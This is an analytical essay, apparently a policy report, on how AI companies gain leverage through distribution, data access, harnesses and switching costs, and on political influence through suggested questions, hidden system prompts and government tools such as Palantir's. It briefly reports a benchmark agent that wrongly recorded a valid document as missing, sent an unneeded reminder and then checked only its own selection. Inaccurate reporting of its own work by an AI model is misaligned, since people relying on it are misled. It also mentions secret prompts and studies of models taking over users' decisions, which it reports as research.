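The search experiment gives some reason to doubt this remedy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a measure of how relevant its results are, only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, and that Bing would gain few users as a result. This is one of their more speculative estimates, because it relies on strong assumptions about Bing's records. Bing also already has plenty of data. Mehta found that even a little more data can noticeably improve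 a small search engine, so a newcomer could gain more than Bing would.

### What the appeal could change

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court of appeals in Washington to overturn the ruling, and it objects separately to sharing its data and to the inclusion of AI products. The Justice Department and the states want a ban on Google's payments for search distribution. They point out that Mehta thought continued payments could weaken the other remedies. He refused a ban because it might harm companies such as Apple, but said he would reconsider if competition did not recover. The Justice Department argues that by then Google could have used its search profits to hold off the new AI companies.

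The experiment suggests that the effect of a ban would depend on what Apple did next. If Apple showed its customers a choice screen, few would leave Google. Making Bing the default would move many more users, but it would hurt the many who prefer Google. Apple might also keep Google as the default without being paid, because it thinks Google is best, and then the ban would save Google billions of dollars. The case for a ban is strongest if it would lead Apple to build its own search engine or make an AI company's product the default.

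The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to share any data. The technical oversight committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who counts as a competitor. Google and the government were still arguing about how to carry out the order in October, when Google complained in a filing that the government was demanding more than the judge had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the court of appeals for a quick hearing, with arguments as soon as 9 December.

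### ChatGPT against the built-in assistants

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without a phone, browser or office program to distribute it. Google and Meta put their assistants into products that billions of people already used and have reached similar numbers of users, but the companies count users differently.

| Assistant | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 800–900 million a week (February 2026) | Active use |
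| ChatGPT subscriptions | About 5% of users (February 2026) | Payment |
| Gemini app | More than 750 million a month (end of 2025) | Active use |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | Active use, including inside Meta's other apps |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 million subscriptions (January 2026) | Payment, mostly by employers |

The ChatGPT figures come from Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?*, and the others come from the companies themselves. None is more recent than February 2026, so they are more useful for seeing what each company counts than for judging who leads now.

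Counting users monthly rather than weekly can make an assistant look much more popular. If 800 million people each opened an assistant once a month, spread evenly over four weeks, it would have 800 million monthly users but 200 million weekly ones. Meta's total is the hardest to interpret because its assistant is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where people may try it once in passing. None of these figures counts people who only see an assistant, so someone who sees the Meta AI button in WhatsApp should appear in Meta's total only if they use it.

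Evans sees the rapid gains of Gemini and Meta AI as a sign that distribution is starting to decide which AI products people use. When typical users cannot tell products apart, he argues, an early lead tends not to last and competition moves to brand and distribution. Meta AI is his best example, since its numbers looked good even though people in the technology industry considered its Llama 4 model a fiasco. Gemini is a less clear example, because Google's models improved over the same period and some people may have started using it for that reason.

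ChatGPT's success still shows that a company can reach a mass audience without an existing product to build on, which rules out the strongest claim for distribution. It also fits the search experiment rather well, because ChatGPT was many people's first assistant, and someone who is satisfied with it and has never tried another is much like a Google user who has never tried Bing. OpenAI became people's starting point by being early, whereas Google has to pay to be the default on other companies' devices.

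Copilot shows how much harder it is to get people to pay. Its 15 million subscriptions were only 3.3 per cent of Microsoft's 450 million paid office subscriptions. Microsoft already had contracts with these customers and could put Copilot in the programs they used every day. But this version cost extra, typically about $30 a month per employee at list price, and somebody in each organisation had to decide that it was worth the money. Microsoft couldn't benefit from inattention as it would with a default, because customers who did nothing didn't get the product.

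The figure does not measure how many office workers use Copilot, since Microsoft also offers a version at no extra charge and some paid subscriptions go unused. It also cannot be compared directly with the 5 per cent of ChatGPT users who pay, because everyone counted as a ChatGPT user has at least opened it. Anthropic has become a leading supplier to businesses even though it has no large consumer platform, so distribution matters less where buyers compare products and pay for them than it does with free assistants.

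### Who controls a question to Siri

Apple gets paid for its search defaults, but it has needed outside help with AI. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini models. Apple's new models would power a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant.

Apple has nearly all the agenda-setting power in this arrangement. A user speaks to Siri, and Apple's software decides whether the request needs a large model and which messages or appointments to send with it. According to the announcement, Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and its own protected servers. Google supplies the technology but doesn't gain the user, who may never learn that Gemini was involved.

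Before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year, a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search in 2022. Google pays Apple for iPhone searches because it can show advertisements to the people making them. Questions to Siri stay with Apple, so Google receives only Apple's fee.

The comparison supports the view that reaching the user is worth more than supplying the answer, though less strongly than the 20 to 1 ratio suggests. Search advertising is a mature business, and nobody yet knows what an assistant's traffic is worth. Apple could also bargain with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have kept the price down. Google could have charged much more if it had been the only company with a suitable model. And Apple needed the deal because it had failed to build a good enough model itself, despite having so many customers.

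### Keeping other companies' assistants out

A platform can exclude rival assistants as well as promote its own. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface that companies use to send and answer messages on WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, the new terms excluded companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI chatbot. Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp, where people had also been able to message assistants from OpenAI and Microsoft.

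Meta said that it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers, and that chatbots strained it by sending so many messages. It also argued that people could still reach other assistants through app stores and websites. Both points are reasonable, but the rule also removed Meta AI's competitors from one of the world's most widely used messaging apps.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission opened a case the same month. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta it intended to impose interim measures, which would restore access before a final decision. Meta responded in March by offering to admit other chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee.

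A high enough fee can shut out a competitor almost as well as a ban. If Meta charged 5 cents a message, a chatbot's developer would owe it $5 a month for a user who receives 100 answers. If only about one user in 20 pays for a subscription, as with ChatGPT, each subscriber would have to bring in $100 a month to cover the fees.

Shops have also started to keep out AI agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon complained that the assistant passed itself off as an ordinary browser, created security risks and made shopping worse for customers. Perplexity replied that the assistant acted for customers with their permission, and that Amazon wanted people to see its advertisements.

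In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts for the time being. She thought Amazon was likely to show that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If her reasoning prevails, online shops will be able to decide which assistants customers may use on their sites, however popular an assistant is. Since February, eBay's user agreement has banned agents that place orders without human review unless eBay permits them.

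Such rules limit the power of whoever owns the assistant. If a customer asks an assistant for running shoes and it can't access Amazon, it can only recommend what other shops sell or send her to Amazon to finish by herself. Amazon loses little by blocking an assistant that few of its customers use, but it would lose sales if most of them began their shopping with that assistant.

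## Do company data and workflows bind customers?

The idea that a company's data ties it to an AI supplier combines three claims: private data improves an assistant's answers, whoever stores the data can charge for access to it, and an assistant's memory and the workflows people build around it make switching hard. Each can be true without the others. For example, a purchasing manager may get useless advice from an assistant that can't see her delivery records, but if every assistant can see them, they don't tie her to any one supplier.

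### What company records add to an answer

*TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026) tested how much private data helps by giving five models 42 tasks from projects to convert business software, mostly SAP's. Each model worked first from the task alone, then with the 25 passages that best matched the task in a collection of documents prepared for one company.

For 14 of the tasks, the answer existed only inside the company, such as how a field in one of its systems corresponds to a field in another. The documents raised accuracy on these tasks from about 23 to about 87 per cent. They added 18 points on tasks whose answers were also in public documentation, and almost nothing on tasks that already contained everything needed. If the graders had just preferred longer answers, accuracy would have risen on those last tasks too.

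The documents made more difference than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, reached 66 per cent without them, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, reached 82 per cent with them. The gap between the two models shrank from 22 points to 8 when both had the documents.

The average gain was 28.9 points, but about three quarters of it came from the 14 company-only tasks, so a department that mostly wants letters rewritten would gain much less. The experiment covers only one company, and Sriram and colleagues did the work at Tessera Labs, which builds such systems. Specialists had selected and written up the documents, so some of the benefit may come from their work rather than from the records themselves. If so, a good consultant could provide part of the benefit without storing anybody's data.

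A firm that runs the search can influence the answers even if somebody else owns the documents. On one task, Tessera's agent scored about 6 per cent although the right notes were in the collection, because its search ranked a general finance document above them. When the researchers moved the notes to a separate topic, its score rose to about 72 per cent. *ENTLORE* (2026) reports a similar effect for eight models that answered questions about an organisation. Without the organisation's documents, they answered between 0 and 8 per cent correctly, depending on the type of question. Given the same documents, they averaged 36 per cent with the weakest search method and 53 per cent with the best.

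A better model still helps when every model gets the same records. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test on workplace records, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 63.9 per cent of the questions correctly and the best open-weight model 50.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate overall, but when the records held no answer, it responded correctly 65.5 per cent of the time, against 87.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A manager who asks about a supplier her company has never used might be safer with Gemini.

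### The software around the model

A harness can also improve a model's answers by giving it better tools or memory. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next. An adapter for OpenAI's models also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long.

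| Model | Standard setup | With retained reasoning and condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public puzzles) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach 100 per cent.

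On the standard setup, replacing Sol with GPT-6 Astra added about 50 points, twice the gain Sol got from the two settings. The puzzles differ, but Sol's overall score of 7.8 per cent suggests that the new model added, if anything, more. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra added less than 8 points, and the adapter added the remaining 30. So the harness mattered less than a new generation of models, but more than a small upgrade.

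This doesn't make a good harness scarce. OpenAI advises every developer to use the two settings, and anyone can download the open-source harness described in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents reports that score for the harness with Claude Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16 per cent. The two scores may not be comparable, because the harness's developers ran the test themselves on 25 games.

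In programming, the choice of harness seems to matter much less. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular harnesses and also repeated runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically changed whether a task succeeded or failed in 13 per cent of cases, as did rerunning the same setup. Changing the model did so in 26 per cent. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, tested with one model, the three harnesses scored within 2 points of each other.

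*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found a similar result using public programming leaderboards. Most models there appear in only one harness, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Among models that appear in several, the model accounted for 81 per cent of the differences in ability on one benchmark and 88 per cent on another, and the harness for 14 and 8 per cent. The estimates for the first benchmark rest on only 10 models and 10 harnesses, and the harness's true share there could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

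The harness can greatly affect cost. For GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models they tested, Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable increase in tasks solved. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

Other tests suggest that the harness can matter more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point range in Claude Opus 4.5's scores across different harnesses, which is larger than the differences between models in the same harness. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), where models operated office and desktop programs through the screen, one open-weight model scored from 9 to 92 per cent across 126 configurations. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 0.733 in a new harness, beating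 Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.680 in an ordinary one. But Opus scored 0.809 in the new harness, and several of the tasks were games such as chess and Sokoban, which are not much like office work.

Poor harnesses probably explain some of this disagreement. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 realistic work tasks. Nine of the models scored 5 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. Within any one harness, the best and worst of those nine models were 11 to 19 points apart. The tenth, a small Qwen model, varied by 39 points across harnesses, largely because it did very badly in two of them. A bad harness can ruin a model's work, but customers have several decent ones to choose from, so a decent harness gives its owner little leverage by itself.

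### Who may open the records

A company's records are scarcer than a harness because nobody else has them. Contracts usually treat them as the customer's. Slack's supplemental terms, for example, refer to "Customer Data". But most legal systems have no general right to own data. A company's rights over its records come from contracts, copyright and trade secret law, and the people whom the records describe have separate rights over their personal data. None of these rights by itself obliges a software maker to let a competitor's AI fetch the records through its API.

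In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns Slack, changed the terms of Slack's API. According to The Star's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports* (2025), applications such as Glean, a workplace search assistant, may no longer copy, index or store Slack data for long, so customers can't add their own Slack messages to their Glean index. Salesforce said it was reinforcing safeguards for customers' data. The technology site Cloud Wars reports that the terms also forbid bulk export through the API and the training of language models on the data. Under a clause in Slack's terms headed "Search Optimization Authorization", however, customers instruct Salesforce to process their data for purposes that include training.

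Slack offers outside companies a real-time search API instead. An assistant that uses it gets only the messages that Slack's search returns. With its own index, Glean could compare a message with an email and a purchase order and decide which to put first. Tessera's agent scored 6 or 72 per cent depending on how its documents were arranged, which suggests how much ranking can matter. Salesforce is therefore in a position to set the agenda even when the customer has chosen another company's assistant.

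Salesforce also charges software companies that connect to the customer records in its main product. Shopifreaks' *Salesforce raises fees for apps that tap its data* (2025) reports that Salesforce pushed Fivetran, which copies data between business systems, and other firms to go through its app store, at a commission of 15 per cent. Salesforce Ben's *Fivetran vs Salesforce Dispute* reports instead that only apps built on Salesforce's own platform owe the 15 per cent, while firms that only connect to it pay a flat fee based on the number of users.

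A revenue share would let Salesforce profit from improvements in other companies' AI, while a flat fee would not. If an AI service earns $1 million from Salesforce's customers, a 15 per cent share costs it $150,000. If its answers improve and it doubles its price without losing customers, it would owe $300,000, but a flat fee would stay the same. Shopifreaks reports that some firms agreed to pay more to keep their access, as one would expect if Salesforce has economic leverage over them.

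An AI agent can get around a closed API by using a program's screen as an employee would. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes this as an alternative to building a connection for every application, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists updating customer records among the model's abilities. The method is still slow. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. That may be acceptable for changing a few records, but it is hardly practical for indexing years of messages. Contracts can also forbid this use of agents, and the disputes over SAP's policy and Amazon's shop have not settled how far such bans reach.

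Investors have not treated stored data as a safe source of profit. The Information reported in March 2026 that shares of Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday had fallen sharply on fears that AI would reduce spending on business applications. A software company can hold its customers' records and still lose revenue if those customers need access for fewer employees.

### What an open standard changes

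Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and its main competitors have adopted it. Under the protocol, a small program called a server handles requests to a data source, such as the manufacturer's purchasing system. The assistant's harness connects to the server and receives a list of the actions the server offers, perhaps "find a supplier" and "read delivery dates", with a description of each. The harness passes this list to the model. If the model selects "read delivery dates", the harness sends the request to the server, which checks permissions, fetches the dates and returns them. The harness then adds them to the model's context.

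A company connecting 4 assistants to 25 business systems would need 100 separate connections without a standard protocol. If each assistant and each system implements the same protocol, the company needs only 29 implementations.

This weakens the labs more than the companies that hold the data. If all four assistants can use the same servers, customers don't have to stay with one to keep the connections they built for it. But the protocol only standardises the form of a request, and data holders can still refuse it. SAP can decide which agents may connect, and Slack can offer search while refusing bulk export. Data holders mainly lose the excuse that a rival's assistant is technically incompatible.

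Lock-in can also grow around an open standard. Messer, a founder with a commercial interest in the subject, recalls that any database can run the standard query language SQL, but Oracle's customers wrote decades of business logic in PL/SQL, an extension that only Oracle's database could run. To leave Oracle, they would have had to rewrite that logic.

OpenAI's retained reasoning might become a similar extension. Developers can keep it from one request to the next, but they can't read it, so they can't translate it for another lab's model. The Strands harness instead kept each game's history in ordinary text files, which any model could read, and its reported score was just as high. At least for tasks like these, a company can choose memory that it can move to another model.

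### What a customer would leave behind

Liu and Han's experiment also measured one barrier to switching, the quality a programmer loses by changing harness. On most models, the loss was too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs of the same harness. But every task started without the instructions and conversations a user might store over a year. Adaptation to one harness can make switching harder. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on the records of one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

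Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of 169 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's agent platform, 52 named it as their primary one. Of the 45 that used Anthropic's, only 17 (38 per cent) named it as primary. Marshall thinks spending figures miss this difference, since a company may pay for a platform it is only trying out. A primary platform determines which agents run, what they are allowed to access and what happens when a step fails, so replacing it should be more work than replacing one on trial.

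The samples are small, and the respondents selected themselves. Even if they had been chosen at random, Anthropic's true share could be anywhere between about 24 and 52 per cent. The leading platform also changed from Microsoft in spring to Anthropic in June, back to Microsoft in July and then to OpenAI in August. Companies are unlikely to have rebuilt their agents that often, and Marshall notes that the mix of respondents changed from month to month.

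Only 16 per cent of respondents named lock-in as their main concern about letting a model provider control their agents. Another 28 per cent named inflexibility across models and tools, which is partly the same concern, because a company that can't use a competitor's model on its platform is partly locked in. The survey did not track respondents as they changed platforms, so it doesn't measure switching costs. Renewal rates would be better evidence, but some of these products are very new. Claude Tag, Narayanan and Kapur's example of an embedded agent, has existed only since June.

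A supplier can charge more than its competitor as long as the difference is too small to justify the cost of switching. Suppose a competitor's purchasing agent would save the manufacturer €1,000 a month. Reconnecting and testing everything costs €6,000, and for three months employees spend an extra €3,000 worth of time each month giving the new agent information the old one already had. Switching therefore costs €15,000 and takes 15 months to pay for itself. If the manufacturer can transfer the old agent's memory and cut the extra work to one month, switching costs €9,000 and pays for itself in nine months.

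### Rights to take data along

Consumers can already transfer some of an assistant's memory. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Claude users can import memories copied from another assistant. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation often entitles people to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have given a service. This right covers what a user typed, but probably not the conclusions an assistant drew about her.

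For companies, the more important law is the European Union's Data Act, whose rules on changing cloud providers took effect in September 2025. As adopted, the act lets a provider require no more than two months' notice and normally gives it 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge customers for switching. An AI assistant sold as a cloud service would probably fall under these rules.

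A customer of cloud software may take the data that its use of the service has generated, which should include an agent's stored memories, but not the provider's trade secrets. The provider has to hand over the data in a usable format, but doesn't have to ensure that everything works equally well elsewhere. A manufacturer might therefore receive 10,000 notes about its suppliers without the software that selected which notes to use.

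### Letting AI do the move

AI agents could reduce these costs by doing the migration. In the example, if an agent reconnected everything for €1,000 instead of €6,000 and the memory was also transferred, the wait would fall from nine months to four. The same ability would threaten SAP and Salesforce, whose customers stay partly because replacing a system of record is a lot of work. Sriram and colleagues describe typical customers as having about 100 systems, 100,000 tables and more than a million lines of custom code, much of it undocumented.

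The results give some support to this idea. With the company's documents, the five models averaged 98.6 per cent on matching data between systems, but only 69.6 per cent on SAP programming. Mapping old fields to new ones may soon take little work, while rewriting custom code still needs a lot of checking. The models answered separate questions, though, and a migration has to get thousands of connected steps right.

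Yao and colleagues found that about half of all attempts at their general tasks earned at least 80 per cent of the credit, but only about a quarter met every requirement. In one task, an agent had to collect documents from several people. It left out a valid declaration, recorded it as missing and sent its author an unnecessary reminder. It then found nothing wrong because it checked only the files it had selected. A company that used an agent to move its purchasing records might discover such an omission only after it had cancelled the old system.

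An agent that migrates a customer's data also needs permission to read the old records, and the supplier that would lose the customer often controls the API. Leaving an AI agent could be easier in this respect, because the customer can tell the old agent to write out what it has stored about each supplier. But if the agent's notes are the only record, nobody can check whether it has left anything out.

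## Does shaping the questions give political influence?

A company has political leverage only if its actions change what citizens or governments consider or decide. Keeping customers through their data and habits doesn't necessarily do that. Citizens and governments need separate treatment because a citizen can switch assistants, while a government can regulate the companies that supply it.

### How many voters ask AI about politics

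AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 21 per cent of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms. ChatGPT came out three weeks after the previous midterms, so this audience grew from almost nothing in four years. But the figure doesn't separate those who had used AI from those who only planned to, and it doesn't show who thought of the questions or whether the answers had any effect.

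Suppose that 21 voters in 100 do ask an assistant about the election, that one in ten of them taps a question the assistant suggests, and that this changes the vote of one in twenty of those who tap. About one voter in 1,000 would then vote differently. That could decide a very close race if all the changes favored the same candidate, but not if they cancelled out. Only the first of these three numbers comes from the poll.

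### Questions that the assistant suggests

Many assistants follow an answer with more questions that the user can tap, and someone has to decide what kind. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot whose makers instructed a model to write six follow-up questions about things the answer had not covered. Two had to go deeper into the same topic and two had to move to a related one. The stated goal was to make users "want to keep using the chatbot". *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) gives instructions for a shopping assistant to offer three options, written from the user's perspective, that narrow a broad request or broaden a specific one.

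Neither set of instructions has a political aim, but a commercial aim could affect politics by accident. If a voter asks how a ballot measure would change her property tax, a follow-up question about a scandal among the measure's supporters may keep her reading longer than one about school budgets. If the company suggested the scandal question for that reason, it would redirect her attention without caring which side wins.

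The best-known experiments on suggested questions used search engines. In *The search suggestion effect* (2024), the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues found that negative suggestions attract far more clicks than others. They estimated that a search engine could turn an even split among undecided voters into roughly 90 to 10 by withholding negative suggestions about one side only. The estimate comes from online experiments, whereas voters in an election also hear about the candidates from many other sources. Part of the effect probably also comes from the search results, because people who click on a negative suggestion go on to read negative pages.

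### Suggestions while people write

An assistant that completes people's sentences can suggest an idea before they have finished thinking. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether such suggestions influence opinions. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with suggestions from a model set up to favour one side. These people were about twice as likely as a control group to argue for that side, but only about a fifth more likely to say they held that view in a survey straight afterwards. The survey was too soon to show whether the change lasted.

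*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that the interface draws the writer's attention to a suggestion, which then affects what feels natural to write next. On this account, the writer works the idea into her own tone and experience until it looks like hers. The paper compares this to agenda-setting by the news media. It acknowledges that its evidence is not strictly causal and that its strongest implications concern assistants that make opinionated suggestions.

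Other researchers let the assistant write the whole opinion. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race, each gave their views on three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then turned the participant's rating, bullet points or paragraph into a new paragraph, which the participant could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 per cent of these paragraphs, and most of the edits were small.

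The share stayed below 30 per cent even when the model had only a rating to work from. A rating shows how strongly somebody agrees with a proposal but not why, so the model had to supply the reasons, and most people kept them. They may have agreed with them or not cared enough to correct them, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But if many voters use the same assistant to write to their representatives, its maker could affect which arguments politicians hear without changing the voters' positions.

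People may rely less on an assistant if they know it has a point of view. In the experiment reported in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants could accept suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they wrote. They relied on the suggestions less when the researchers presented the AI as having values. The instructions asked for people's stories, though, and the results might differ for political writing.

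### Separating the question from the answer

Most research on AI and political opinion measures how the models' answers affect people's opinions. In the largest experiments, reported by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to models set up to persuade them. The models changed opinions, and 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained in a follow-up a month later. A company that only chose which question people asked would not directly control such persuasion. To do that, it would need to own the model, instruct it or pick one with a suitable political slant.

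*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the question. Participants in the treatment group discussed a political topic with a chatbot, while a control group chatted about travel. For the treatment group, the researchers pre-filled the text box with an opening message asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help explore the user's own views. Participants could change the message. Comparing the groups shows the effect of the whole conversation, but not the effect of a different opening message, because everyone in the treatment group was given the same one.

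An experiment could measure the effect of the question by varying the opening message at random and keeping the model the same. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a new railway with the same assistant. Half begin with a prepared question about its cost, and half with one about journey times. If 52 per cent of the first half and 58 per cent of the second support the railway afterwards, the choice of question moved support by 6 points, even if every answer was accurate. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with an AI assistant and a political topic.

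There is equally little evidence on unrequested briefings, such as the daily overview Microsoft is testing in Copilot. The closest evidence is still the 1982 experiment in which extra television stories raised viewers' concern about defence. An AI briefing might have a larger effect because it is personal, or a smaller one because it mostly concerns meetings and email.

### Asking the assistant what to do

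Some users leave the decision itself to the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and ones in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions that depend on their values. In one hypothetical political example, a person who cares about a forest has no time to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. She asks an AI to draft one, and the draft fails to reflect her position.

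The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm, which another Claude model judged from the text of the conversation. Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048 per cent of conversations showed a user acting on a distorted belief, and 0.018 per cent showed signs, such as regret, that a user had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Sharma and colleagues consider these numbers a lower bound, since people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot.

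Someone who asks "what should I do?" lets the assistant choose both the options and the answer, so it makes little sense to ask whether the influence came through the question or the answer. Commercial pressure may encourage such conversations, because users gave the riskier ones a thumbs-up more often than average.

Models also differ in how readily they take over a decision. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) ran 25 models through 3,000 tests with simulated users. In some tests, the user asked the model to make an important life decision, promised to act on the answer and gave reasons, such as stress, why the model should decide. A model scored well if it left the decision to the user. Across the six kinds of behaviour tested, the models' support for users' control over their own lives was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. Because the users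 were simulated, the study did not measure how people respond.

### Instructions that users don't see

The owner of an app can influence answers as well as questions by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message and prioritises over it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of command in which the model developer's basic rules come first, then the app owner's instructions, and then the user's. The app's owner can therefore tell the model to favour a viewpoint, but only within limits that the model's developer sets.

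Most companies keep their system prompts secret, tell the model not to reveal them, and can change them in minutes. In July 2025, xAI edited the prompt of its assistant Grok several times within a week. It deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and three days later added a similar one. Three days after that, it told Grok to base its responses on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Outsiders can follow these changes because xAI publishes the prompt. If it were secret, they would have to infer the changes from Grok's answers.

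Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users, who overwhelmingly wanted to know more about these instructions and valued privacy and freedom from bias most. The survey did not measure whether a hidden instruction had ever changed their views. The Grok episode proves that a company can change the politics of its chatbot's answers overnight, but it does not prove that voters' views shifted with them.

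### Palantir between the data and the models

Fewer people ask the questions inside a government, but their decisions affect everyone. Palantir, an American software company, connects an agency's data to AI models so that staff can search it, analyse it and act on it. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to sort and analyse intelligence. The models in Maven come from other companies, so Palantir is in a position to shape the questions staff ask without a frontier model of its own.

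Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, presents this as protection for customers. In *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI*, Vellante (2026) reports that Karp accuses the makers of frontier models of wanting to extract companies' knowledge and destroy the advantage those companies get from their own data. Vellante, an industry analyst, agrees that the fight is about control rather than the choice of model. Karp has an obvious interest in this argument, since Palantir sells the alternative. A customer that fears losing control of its knowledge to a model developer could also fear becoming dependent on Palantir.

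In May 2025, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had expanded Palantir's work across federal agencies, and critics feared that officials would merge separate agencies' data on each American. Palantir denied collecting data to spy on Americans unlawfully, and it has long maintained that its customers own their data and decide how to use it. Customers' ownership of the data doesn't settle how much Palantir's software affects what an official notices, since somebody has to decide which records it connects and which results it shows first.

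Military targeting is a high-stakes example. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told the American programme Face the Nation that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar described targeting as a process and denied that AI picks the targets. His interviewer also asked about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

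Sankar may be right that a person makes every decision, but his own figures raise doubt about how much that person can check. Fifty people working 40 hours a week for two weeks have 4,000 hours, or four hours for each of 1,000 strikes. One person with four hours for the whole list has about 14 seconds per strike. Commanders and lawyers may review the plan separately, which would add time. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, an officer with 14 seconds per strike keeps formal authority while much of the real authority passes to whoever determined what the system put on the list.

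Palantir is not necessarily the one shaping the questions. Military staff set the objectives and, according to Sankar, the people who build applications on the system choose their own models. Nobody has shown publicly that Palantir's design led the military to consider or choose something it otherwise would not have. Without such a case, Palantir's position is a good reason for auditors to examine it, but doesn't pass the test for political leverage.

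Managers can also increase an assistant's role by ordering staff to use it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who wants staff to learn the skill and tells them not to come into the office with work they haven't "run through AI at least once". If all staff complied, every paper that reached the official would have passed through one of a few approved assistants, and an idea that all of those assistants tend to leave out would be less likely to reach the official.

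### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In practice, it came to depend on Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that it had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute that followed.

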